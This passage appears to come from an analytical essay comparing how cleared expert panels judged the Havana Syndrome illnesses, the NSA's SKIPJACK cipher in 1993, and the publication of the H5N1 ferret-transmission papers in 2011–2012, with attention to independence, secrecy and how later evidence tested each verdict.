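| JASON, 2018 | What made the sounds that people recorded in Havana, and could it have hurt them? | Recordings from eight incidents, and reports of the symptoms | Insects most likely made the sounds, and microwaves or ultrasound were very unlikely to be involved. The cause of the illnesses stayed open. |
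| National Academies, 2020 | What could explain the illnesses of embassy staff? | Published studies, briefings and accounts from patients, but not the classified investigations | Directed pulses of radio energy were the most plausible cause of those considered. No numerical confidence, and other causes remained possible. |
| Intelligence experts panel, 2022 | What physical mechanisms could cause such symptoms? | Classified documents, medical information and interviews | Pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" explain some cases, with gaps in the evidence. |
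| Intelligence agencies, 2023 | Was a foreign adversary responsible? | Intelligence reports and investigations of cases | Five agencies said "very unlikely", with moderate or moderate-to-high confidence. Two said "unlikely", with low confidence. |
| Intelligence agencies, 2025 | The same | The earlier evidence and newer intelligence | Five agencies still said "very unlikely". Two saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had at least developed a suitable weapon, with low confidence. |

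JASON and the Academies seem to contradict each other about microwaves, partly because they started from different evidence. JASON started from the recordings and argued that no single source of energy could have made both the recorded sounds and the reported injuries. That argument works well against a weapon that makes a noise but less well against a silent beam, because pulsed microwaves can make a person hear clicks that a microphone would not pick up. If crickets made the recorded sounds, the recordings may have had nothing to do with the illnesses.

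The Academies' committee gave more weight to what patients said they felt at the start, such as pressure or sound that seemed to come from one direction. This explains only part of the disagreement, since JASON thought microwaves very unlikely to be involved at all. Neither group had a device to examine or a measurement of anyone's exposure, so each had to judge how far unusual symptoms could substitute for physical evidence.

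The Academies' finding is also easy to overstate. Its committee judged radio energy more plausible than the other causes it considered, including chemicals, infections and psychological factors. But the most plausible cause can still be unlikely if the alternatives are weak, and the committee did not estimate the chance that anyone had used a radio weapon.

The 2022 panel appeared to confirm the Academies' finding with secret evidence, which was useful because the Academies' committee had worked without the classified investigations. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, led both groups, so their agreement supports the finding less strongly than agreement between two entirely separate groups would have.

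The 2022 panel and the 2023 assessment are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested, because a beam may be physically able to cause the symptoms even if no adversary has ever aimed one at a diplomat. The panel considered mechanisms and did not try to name a culprit, while the agencies looked for signs of one. The director of national intelligence said in a statement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases IC assessment on AHIs*, that the agencies had continued to investigate whether a foreign actor was involved in a subset of cases.

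Lillis reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* that William Burns, the CIA director at the time, had expected the investigation to find Russia responsible. He gradually changed his view as his analysts kept finding no definitive evidence against any country. This is some evidence that the analysts weren't simply telling their superiors what they wanted to hear. They faced serious obstacles, because the victims had different symptoms and doctors examined some of them long after the symptoms began. Officials said that other causes explained the vast majority of cases.

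The split among the agencies came more from judgment, and people who weigh missing intelligence differently can disagree indefinitely. In 2023, the two less certain agencies had reviewed the same evidence as the other five but worried more about gaps in what American spies had managed to collect. By 2025, one of the two dissenting agencies saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people. The other saw a similar chance that such a weapon existed but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported cases.

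### The assessments withdrawn in 2026

On 11 June 2026 a deputy to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, signed a memo revoking both assessments (14ymedio, *Revoked*, 2026). Gabbard's office told the intelligence agencies that their authors had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. It also said officials had limited the collection of new intelligence and then treated the resulting lack of evidence as support for their view. An official told The Washington Times (2026) that the decision fulfilled Gabbard's promise to review the assessments.

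Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), welcomed the withdrawal and said the 2023 assessment had misrepresented an NIH study, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*. Outsiders may be able to check this complaint against the published research, but they can't check the charge about excluded intelligence without the secret files.

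The charges are serious and may be correct, but the source is not neutral. The illnesses had been a priority for Gabbard and her allies in Congress, and she withdrew the assessments shortly before she was due to leave office. The withdrawal was not a finding that Russia or anyone else attacked the diplomats, and Lillis reported that it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow.

Other parts of the government still treat a weapon as a real possibility. In the last days of the Biden administration, officials secretly spent more than $10 million on a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. The device may show that such a weapon is practical, which bears on the question the 2022 panel considered, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone used one.

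*Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (Cody, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Pentagon had paid nearly $3 million to affected personnel and renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team. The new name suggests that directed energy caused the illnesses, which no public review has established. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a firm that tracks people through their phones has joined the government's effort. Location records might provide a new kind of evidence by showing whether the same foreign agents were near several victims.

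The public summaries differ in how easily they could mislead readers. JASON's report stayed secret until a redacted version came out in 2021, so people who read the Academies' report in 2020 could not know why another panel had rejected microwaves as the cause. The 2022 summary described what could have caused the symptoms, and many readers could easily have taken it as a statement about what did. The 2023 and 2025 summaries were more informative about doubt because they reported how many agencies disagreed and how confident each side was. They still left out most of the intelligence, so readers could not tell which side had the better case.

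## The 1993 review of the secret cipher SKIPJACK

Nobody can say for certain which panels were right about the Vela flash and the diplomats' illnesses, because most of the secret evidence has not been released. The review of SKIPJACK, a cipher that the NSA designed for public use but kept secret, is much easier to check. In the summer of 1993, five outside experts examined the cipher and told the public that it was strong. The NSA published it in 1998, and any cryptographer could then test their verdict. Outsiders cannot yet do the same with the findings that AI companies withheld in 2026.

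### A cipher with a spare key

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros that the sender and receiver share. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would scramble ordinary telephone calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher with a 56-bit key. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze recalled that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to a new NSA chip and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices. An NSA official said instead that AT&T came to the agency with concerns about national security, according to minutes in the National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board's *1993 Annual Report* (1994).

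The White House announced the chip, known as Clipper, on 16 April 1993. It encrypted calls with SKIPJACK, which has an 80-bit key, but it also gave the police a way to listen:

1. Each chip had a permanent key of its own. Two government agencies would each hold one part of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit packet called the law enforcement access field. The packet held the chip's serial number, the key for that call (locked with the chip's permanent key) and a 16-bit checksum, a short code that let the receiving chip check that the packet was valid.
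3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would read the serial number, get both parts of the permanent key from the two agencies, and unlock the key for the call.

EFF's *Answers to Clipper Questions* (1993), a newsletter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, includes the White House's replies on why SKIPJACK had to stay secret. If the NSA published the cipher, anyone, including people hostile to the United States, could build it into products without an escrow feature. The NSA also classified every cipher it used for defense systems.

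SKIPJACK's secrecy made it hard for cryptographers to trust. William Murray, a security consultant, told the advisory board in June that people trusted DES because the government had made it public and let outsiders review it. SKIPJACK came from an agency that intercepts communications, and critics feared it contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the designer decrypt messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency proposing Clipper, answered that a trapdoor would be unnecessary because the police could get keys with a court order. This was a fair point about the police, but it would not reassure anyone worried about eavesdropping without a court order.

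### Choosing the five

The White House therefore promised to let respected outside experts see the cipher and report publicly. NIST invited 11 people, according to Gomes (1993), in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*. They had to get a security clearance and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The other five divided up the work:

| Reviewer | Employer | Separate task |
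|---|---|---|
| Ernest Brickell | Sandia National Laboratories | Specified a set of tests |
| Dorothy Denning | Georgetown University | Refined and ran tests at the NSA, and analyzed the cipher's structure |
| Stephen Kent | BBN Communications | Compared SKIPJACK with secret NSA ciphers that Kent already knew |
| David Maher | AT&T | Developed a way of assessing the risks |
| Walter Tuchman | Amperif | Studied the chip's defenses against people who take it apart |

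Skeptics had good reason to question the reviewers' independence. Maher's employer was about to sell telephones containing the chip, and he kept working on them during the review. Another reviewer worked at Sandia, a government laboratory. On 2 June, almost three weeks before the reviewers first met, Denning had told the advisory board that Clipper was an excellent approach, that its encryption was strong and that the cipher should stay secret. None of this makes their verdict wrong, and people without relevant experience could hardly have followed the NSA's work in the time available. But agreement from a known critic would have given the public more reason to trust the verdict than Denning's agreement did.

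The terms were better than JASON's in one important way. The government committed to a public report before the reviewers had seen any evidence, and the reviewers signed the report by name. NIST had asked for individual findings, but the five reviewers agreed in June to combine theirs, so readers can't tell whether any of them was less confident than the others.

### Five weeks with the NSA

The reviewers met from 21 to 23 June at an Institute for Defense Analyses supercomputing center in Maryland. SKIPJACK's designer explained the purpose of each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how the agency had tried to break it. The reviewers then worked separately, met again from 19 to 21 July, and issued the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) on 28 July. They wrote that the agency's staff had been forthcoming.

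The reviewers ran several tests of their own. They used a Cray supercomputer at the NSA to check whether SKIPJACK's output looked random and whether any of it was correlated with the key or the original message, and they found no pattern. NSA staff helped program and run these tests. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer outside the panel, also contributed suggestions. Good results were necessary but not very reassuring, because a cipher with a trapdoor could also produce random-looking output.

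Denning's analysis of the structure was more demanding. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the cipher changes that difference. Regular patterns in the changes can reveal the key. The reviewers concluded that no such attack on SKIPJACK would be faster than trying every key.

The reviewers also checked SKIPJACK for two minor faults of DES. A few DES keys are weak because of a symmetry in the cipher. The reviewers saw no such symmetry in SKIPJACK and found no weakness when they tried a key of all zeros and one of all ones. SKIPJACK also lacks the second fault, which is that flipping every bit of both the message and the key flips every bit of the output. In DES, this lets an attacker search the keys in half the time.

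Brickell and colleagues admitted they did not have time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's, which would have taken many years. They concentrated instead on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. Some of the cipher's techniques were more than 40 years old, and its first design dated from 1987. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year, and the designers had removed features that might hint at a weakness. The head of the evaluation team believed that nobody could do better than trying every key.

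Most of the case for SKIPJACK came from the NSA, which had designed it. This was reasonable evidence that the cipher was strong, because it closely resembled ciphers the NSA used for the government's own secrets, but weaker evidence against a deliberate trapdoor, because an agency that had planted one would have given the reviewers the same confident briefing. Comparing SKIPJACK with the NSA's secret ciphers helped with the trapdoor question, because the reviewers could ask the NSA to explain any differences, but outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

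The report reached three conclusions:

- There was no significant risk that anyone would break SKIPJACK by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years.
- There was no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut.
- The cipher had to stay secret to protect law enforcement and national security, but its strength did not depend on secrecy.

### The arithmetic of an 80-bit key

Anyone could check the first conclusion without a clearance, because it depends almost entirely on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. SKIPJACK's key has 24 more bits than DES's, so the number of keys to try is larger by a factor of:

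2^80 / 2^56 = 2^24 = 16,777,216

The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing power would halve every 18 months. SKIPJACK's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, and each halving offsets one bit, so breaking SKIPJACK would cost as much after 36 years, in 2029, as breaking DES did in 1993. Reaching that point would take 24 years if costs halved every year and 48 if they halved every two years.

The report also estimated how long particular machines would take to try every key. One processor of a Cray supercomputer, trying about 89,000 keys a second, would take more than 400 billion years. A hypothetical machine with 1.2 billion special chips costing $1 each would take a year.

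The calculation is correct, but the reassurance the reviewers drew from it depended on DES being safe in 1993. They took DES as their benchmark because nobody had shown they could break it. Their own example suggests that this was a rather low standard. If the imaginary $1.2 billion machine could test DES keys at the same speed, it would try them all in about two seconds. A version with $120,000 worth of the same chips would need about five hours. Nobody could buy such chips for $1 in 1993, but the reviewers were forecasting 30 to 40 years ahead.

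### A favorable verdict that changed few minds

In June, before the review started, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an advocacy group, told the advisory board that the experts might well find no trapdoor in SKIPJACK. The *CPSR NIST Crypto Statement* (Rotenberg, Sobel and Banisar, 1993) argued that this would still be inadequate for a public standard, because the reviewers probably could not publish their assessments in scientific journals and skeptics would "remain in the dark about the actual design of the chip". This objection applies to every cleared panel, however good its members are.

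Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival form of encryption, complained that the experts would see only part of the system. He told Gomes there were "a million other places" to interfere with it, including the hardware. The reviewers agreed that the whole system mattered. They called their report "interim" because officials were still designing the escrow arrangements, and they promised a final report on all of it.

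Some people who distrusted the program were ready to believe that the cipher was sound. In *Re: Skipjack Panel*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, the AT&T engineer Stewart (1993) reasoned that the NSA probably wanted a strong cipher, because its reputation had suffered over DES and customers could buy other products. This argument was based on the agency's incentives, not the panel's tests. Stewart was much more suspicious of key escrow.

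In September, CPSR published NIST's account of why it had convened the panel. NIST said the experts were there to satisfy themselves about the cipher, to "encourage widespread acceptance" of it in the market. It argued that the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its rules on openness did not apply because the experts were not advising the government. NIST also had no records of the evidence the experts had seen, and any such papers would be at the NSA, according to *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* (Sobel, 1993). NIST had in effect admitted that it wanted an endorsement, which was damaging even though the endorsement turned out to be deserved.

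In June the advisory board recommended that the government not extend key escrow beyond its existing plans until people understood the policy and technical problems. Only the board's NSA member objected. Denning presented the panel's report to the board on 29 July. The board still had concerns afterwards, and called on the government to settle questions about law enforcement, trade and people's interests at home and abroad before approving any new cryptographic standard. The report did not cover most of the board's questions because the panel had been addressing a mathematical one.

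The government went ahead anyway, and by May 1994 Clipper was a voluntary federal standard. Private buyers were harder to persuade, and Blaze recalled that AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on the system.

### What happened when the cipher became public

NIST published SKIPJACK's full description on its website on 24 June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. SKIPJACK scrambles a message in 32 rounds, repeating similar steps with different parts of the key. Cryptographers usually start by attacking a version with fewer rounds, because the number of rounds they can break gives some idea of the safety margin.

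A team in Israel posted its first results the next day, after several hours of work. In *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) showed that they could break 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. They suggested that the design might lack "huge margins of safety". Five days later, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, they described an attack on a version with all 32 rounds but without four of its XORs, simple operations that combine two strings of bits.

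A third note, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, followed on 2 July. The team had now removed only three of the cipher's 320 XORs, and a personal computer could break the altered version in seconds, using about 500 chosen messages. This is not an attack on SKIPJACK itself, and a small, well-chosen change can ruin a good cipher.

The best-known result, from 1999, appeared in full in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005). The paper shows that if two messages differ only in a certain way, 24 rounds of SKIPJACK can never turn that difference into certain others. An attacker can therefore rule out any key that implies such an impossible change took place. The attack eliminates about seven-eighths of the possible keys this way and tries the rest one by one.

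The attack works on 31 of SKIPJACK's 32 rounds. It takes about 2^78 steps, which is only four times faster than trying all 2^80 keys, and it needs at least 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker and more than 2 million terabytes of memory. Against all 32 rounds, ruling out each wrong key would take as much work as about 2,000 encryptions, so trying the key would be quicker.

Biham and colleagues listed the attacks that cryptographers had found by 2005. The only one that worked on the full cipher was a general method that first requires as much work as trying every key. Nobody appears to have published a faster attack on all 32 rounds since, and nobody has shown a trapdoor. The list also marks several attacks by another team as faulty, because of an error that a French cryptographer had found in 2001. This shows an advantage of open review, since few people are in a position to notice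 such a mistake by a cleared panel.

The panel's finding that a shortcut attack was unlikely to break SKIPJACK has therefore held up for 33 years, and the cipher has been public for the last 28. As the reviewers predicted, publishing the cipher did not weaken it. Their forecast about attacks that try every key covers another three years.

The report did not indicate how many rounds of SKIPJACK the reviewers or the NSA could break, so a cautious user could not tell whether the cipher was comfortably strong or barely strong enough. Within about a year of its declassification, outsiders found an attack that worked on all but one of its rounds. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed and seen no reason to add more, or it may have been lucky. The panel saw the agency's evaluation and could perhaps have said which was true, although even disclosing the number of breakable rounds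 might have revealed something about the NSA's methods.

### The flaw outside the cipher

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a serious fault in Clipper's escrow system without a clearance or any secret documents. He and a colleague had posted online a factual summary of an NSA briefing. The agency then invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of a computer card containing a more advanced version of the chip. It hoped he would find interesting uses for the card and agreed that he could publish the results.

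Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using SKIPJACK without giving the police access. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid packet, and it rejected old packets and packets with a single altered bit. But it had no access to the other chip's serial number or permanent key, so Blaze concluded that it must be relying entirely on the 16-bit checksum.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 (2^16) possible values, so someone could feed random packets to a chip until it accepted one, which would take about that many tries. The chip at the other end of the call would then accept the same packet and decrypt normally. The users would get the full strength of SKIPJACK, and the police would find nothing useful in the packet.

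Blaze wrote up the finding in April 1994 and sent a copy to the NSA. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. On 2 June, NIST correctly pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the trick did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper's users. Blaze's draft put the trick's delay at 28 minutes, which was far too long for setting up a phone call but would matter less for e-mail. NIST added that criminals had easier options, such as buying a different device, and that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the access feature.

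If so, the cleared reviewers either did not hear about this weakness or did not tell the public. They may have been saving it for the final report. On 3 May, Denning had told a House subcommittee that the panel had examined the secret method of making the packets and "found no vulnerabilities". *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (Denning, 1994) describes a check on whether the packets exposed users' keys, not on whether users could cheat the police. Denning and Blaze could therefore both be right, but a member of Congress who heard only the testimony could have gained too much confidence in the system.

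Blaze's result also weakened the panel's argument for secrecy. The reviewers had said that publishing SKIPJACK would let people build devices that used the cipher without giving the police access. Blaze showed that people could do much the same with genuine chips while the cipher was still secret.

The promised final report does not seem to have appeared. In July 1993, Denning agreed to brief the advisory board again when the panel finished, and in May 1994 she told Congress that the review of the whole escrow system was still under way. In June 1994, Kent chaired a study of encryption policy for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The study's panel brought together supporters and critics, including Denning, a lawyer from CPSR and an NSA official (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*), but the study was not the security review that the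 five had promised.

Clipper would probably have failed even with a longer checksum. Blaze thought that a growing store of everyone's keys would attract thieves, and that few people would pay for a special chip when software could do the same job. The panel never published a judgment on how well the escrow agencies would protect those keys, although this was much of what the public wanted to know. The panel had already finished the part of the review that the government most needed to promote Clipper, so the sponsor had little reason to hurry the rest.

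## The US biosecurity board and the H5N1 flu papers

In 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had to advise whether journals should withhold parts of two unclassified scientific papers. The board advises the US government on dual-use research, which is biological research that has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone do harm. The five SKIPJACK reviewers, by contrast, had judged whether a secret government algorithm was sound.

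The board had to judge facts, such as how dangerous the viruses in the papers were and whether a reader could make them. It also had to say what the journals should publish, which depends on how much risk a person will accept for the sake of open science. Later evidence can more easily show that a panel got its facts wrong than that it accepted too much or too little risk.

### Cleared scientists with no power over publication

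The government created the board after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and it first met in 2005. It is a federal advisory committee, and federal law now requires it to exist. Under the 2024 charter, posted on the National Institutes of Health web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary names the chair and appoints up to 25 voting members for terms of up to four years. Their fields can range from virology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. At least eight departments and offices, including the Pentagon and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, send nonvoting representatives.

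Holtcamp (2012) reported in *One Study, Two Paths* that board members held Secret clearances, the middle of the three levels, at the time of the flu dispute. They could therefore hear a classified briefing about who might misuse a paper. But Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority to stop a journal from publishing or to demand changes. It could advise the government, which could then ask the journals to cooperate.

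NIH runs the board and had paid for both flu studies, which put it in an awkward position. Under the charter, an NIH employee calls the meetings, approves the agendas and may end a meeting early. The director of the NIH institute that funded the studies sat on the board as a non-voting member.

### The advice to leave out the methods

H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's team worked with a less virulent hybrid.

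The results were a useful warning that H5N1 might one day start a pandemic by itself, but a capable laboratory might also learn from them how to make a virus that could start one. Fouchier had added to the alarm by telling a conference that the result was "very bad news". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the press also picked up his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

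White House national security staff saw the manuscripts in the autumn of 2011 and raised concerns with the health department, which asked the board for advice. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who was on the board, wrote in *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) that the members spent hundreds of hours on the papers, all in closed meetings. The research was already finished when it reached the board. Ehrlich thought someone should have flagged it years earlier, because it clearly belonged to the kinds of experiment that official reports had singled out for scrutiny in 2004 and 2007.

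On 20 December the board advised the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted the full papers to be available to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need to see them.

Accounts of the vote differ. Holtcamp reported that all 23 members supported redaction. Paul Keim, the acting chair, told a Senate committee that the members had unanimously opposed full publication but had split over redaction (*Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, 2012). Keim's account is probably more accurate, since as chair he would know, and it means some members disliked the compromise from the start.

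The next month, NIH (2012) called the recommendations non-binding. Both journals held the papers anyway, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

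### The reversal in March 2012

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The meeting was closed, and most participants were flu researchers, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts*. Participants favored publishing both papers in full, a view that Holtcamp attributed to 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries. Researchers in this field had an obvious interest in publishing such work. But the authors also presented data in Geneva that the American board had not seen, and they then revised their papers. At the end of the month, Fouchier said publicly that the altered virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air.

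The US government asked the board to look at the revised papers. On 29 and 30 March the members read them, questioned both authors, heard from flu experts, journal editors and health officials, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

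NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out the reasons on both sides of the split vote:

| Question about Fouchier's paper | The 12 members in favor | The 6 members against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | Not as written | Yes, directly |
| How dangerous was the altered virus? | It did not seem to be both highly harmful and able to spread through the air | It seemed able to spread through the air and about as harmful as natural H5N1 |
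| Would publication help public health? | It could improve the monitoring of wild viruses and preparations for a pandemic | Not soon, and it might distract from mutations that matter more in nature |

The second row shows a factual disagreement between people who had read the same paper and questioned the same author. Most cleared panels in earlier disputes did not disclose such differences. The NSABB disclosed how many members took each side and what the dissenters argued, which is more than JASON or the SKIPJACK reviewers did. It could do this because the members' reasons depended mainly on the papers, and only the briefing was classified.

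The shorter statement that NSABB (2012) issued on the day of the vote gave the 12 to 6 count but omitted the minority's reasons and the requirement that Fouchier clarify the paper first. It also omitted the longer document's warning that the published paper should not include further information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly harmful and transmissible through the air.

The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. NIH director Collins (2012) said in a statement that the health secretary agreed and that the information had clear value for pandemic preparedness. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's paper took longer because the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop its submission (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*), and *Science* published it later that year.

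### Osterholm's complaint and the NIH reply

One of the six dissenters was Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. On 12 April he sent NIH a six-page letter, which someone leaked to the press. He argued in it that NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought the officials wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

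The fullest account of Osterholm's letter is in CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm's center publishes CIDRAP News, though its reporters also covered the reply at length. Osterholm wrote that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, so the decision would affect them. He also wrote that nobody who tracked H5N1 on the ground spoke about whether the data would help. According to the letter, Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result, not in the paper, that could raise the same problem again, so publishing now would only "kick the can down the road".

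Osterholm criticized the classified briefing most harshly, calling it one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" of its kind. It did not cover scientists who might copy the experiments without proper precautions, or extremists who might use the virus against farm animals.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, replied on 25 April. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quotes her as writing that there was "no 'right answer'" that NIH wanted. Patterson said that the board's members were impartial experts, and that Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing arguments at the meeting. NIH had sent the members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that an agriculture official and a senior WHO official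 had represented the people who monitor the virus.

The reply rebuts the charge of bad faith persuasively but is weaker on the charge of imbalance. Eight days' notice of an agenda gives a member little time to find other speakers, and two senior officials are a poor substitute for people who collect samples in affected countries. Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested experts, while Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions. Neither letter shows who was right, though the rest of their correspondence presumably would.

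Patterson could not discuss the briefing's contents but said that many members had found it "thorough and helpful". Outsiders had two opposite descriptions of the secret briefing, both from people entitled to know about it, and could not tell which was right. Ehrlich, another dissenter, said that Osterholm's letter made "very valid points". At a hearing on 26 April, Senator Joseph Lieberman said the letter made a serious charge (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Biological Security*, 2012).

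### Secrets that had already spread

Some people thought the debate had come too late. Holtcamp noted that once researchers have written a manuscript, it is almost impossible to control its spread. By the time the board gave its first advice, the authors, two journals and several government offices had the H5N1 papers. The two teams were in different countries and had found some of the same mutations, so a third team might well find them too. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write the National Academies' 2004 report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that the United States could classify only American research.

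This is a strong argument against relying on redaction to keep a method secret permanently, but a less convincing one that redaction achieves nothing. Copies held by dozens of scientists and officials are harder for an attacker to get than a paper in *Science*, and a delay of a few years might give governments time to improve vaccines. The better objection was the practical one that withholding the methods from everyone would also keep them from health officials who might need them.

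The December advice had depended on sharing the details selectively, but no system existed for doing so. A classified appendix would have been useless to health officials in the countries where the virus was spreading, since foreigners rarely qualify for American clearances. Any other system needed people to decide who had a legitimate need and to check applicants, as well as a legal basis for refusing everyone else. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

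### What changed the votes

Three explanations fit the reversal, and they are hard to separate because all three changed between December and March.

The board said the additional information had changed its assessment of risk and benefit. The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than many people had feared, and unpublished field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot a dangerous strain. This explanation fits Kawaoka's paper well, because Osterholm and the other dissenters all voted to publish it even though they were willing to vote against a paper outright.

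The classified briefing probably mattered as well. Keim testified that officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center gave it, and that it left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse and that refusing to publish would very likely have undesirable political consequences. Intelligence officials may well know more than virologists about what terrorists are trying to do, but the second impression concerned diplomacy. It seems to have carried over into the board's public findings, which included a concern that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information.

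The board's formal instructions still let it recommend partial publication. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had, in practice, removed that option, leaving the board to choose between full publication and none. A member who preferred partial publication to full publication, and full publication to none, would have opposed full publication in December and supported it in March without changing any beliefs about the virus.

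Eighteen members voted in March, five fewer than Holtcamp's count for December. Absences can't explain the result, because Fouchier's paper would still have passed by 12 votes to 11 if five more members had voted against it.

The lack of a workable way to redact Fouchier's paper probably decided the vote for at least some of the 12. Berns said that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work", though Holtcamp also reported a consensus on the board that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. The majority and the minority also agreed that the government urgently needed a controlled way to share sensitive results. Members would have had less reason to press this point if they were fully satisfied that the paper was harmless. The 12 to 6 vote is therefore weaker evidence that the paper was safe than it first appears, since some members may have voted to publish only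 because complete suppression seemed worse.

The verdict has held up fairly well on risk, since nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper, though the same would be expected if few people had both the skill and the wish to do so. The promised benefits are harder to identify. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reviewed the wider field of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It found that scientists had learned from these experiments how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts did not broadly agree on how far the work had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

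The secrecy of the first round did lasting damage. Ehrlich wrote that leaks and mistaken press reports hurt the board's credibility while its members, sworn to confidentiality, could not correct them. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, set its own agenda and see security information. Agencies would have only a limited part in discussing research they had funded. These changes would answer most of Osterholm's complaint, though the president would presumably control the appointments.

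### From finished papers to research proposals

After the flu dispute, the government moved its main checks earlier in the research process. A policy issued on 29 March 2012, during the board's second meeting, required federal agencies to look for dangerous research among the projects they were funding or considering. It covered 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Epstein found that the policy would have caught Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work at the proposal stage. In 2013 the health department added a special review for experiments likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals.

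NIH lists no meetings of the board between November 2012 and October 2014, and in 2014 the government replaced a group of its members. That summer, federal laboratories admitted to a series of accidents, including shipments of anthrax that should have been dead but was live. In October, the White House paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. Such work had become known as gain-of-function research, a confusing name because it also covers a lot of harmless genetics research.

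Officials asked the board to recommend rules for lifting the pause. This time the board had more help, including two public symposia held by the National Academies and an analysis of risks and benefits by the contractor Gryphon Scientific. In its May 2016 report, the board proposed extra review for a small class of "gain-of-function research of concern", its term for work that could produce a pathogen both highly virulent and highly transmissible in people. The White House and the health department issued new review policies in 2017. The board published another set of proposals in March 2023, and a broader federal policy followed in 2024.

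These reports dealt with general rules for research, so the board could work largely in public and readers could judge its reasoning. Writing them suited an advisory committee better than giving an urgent, secret verdict on two manuscripts.

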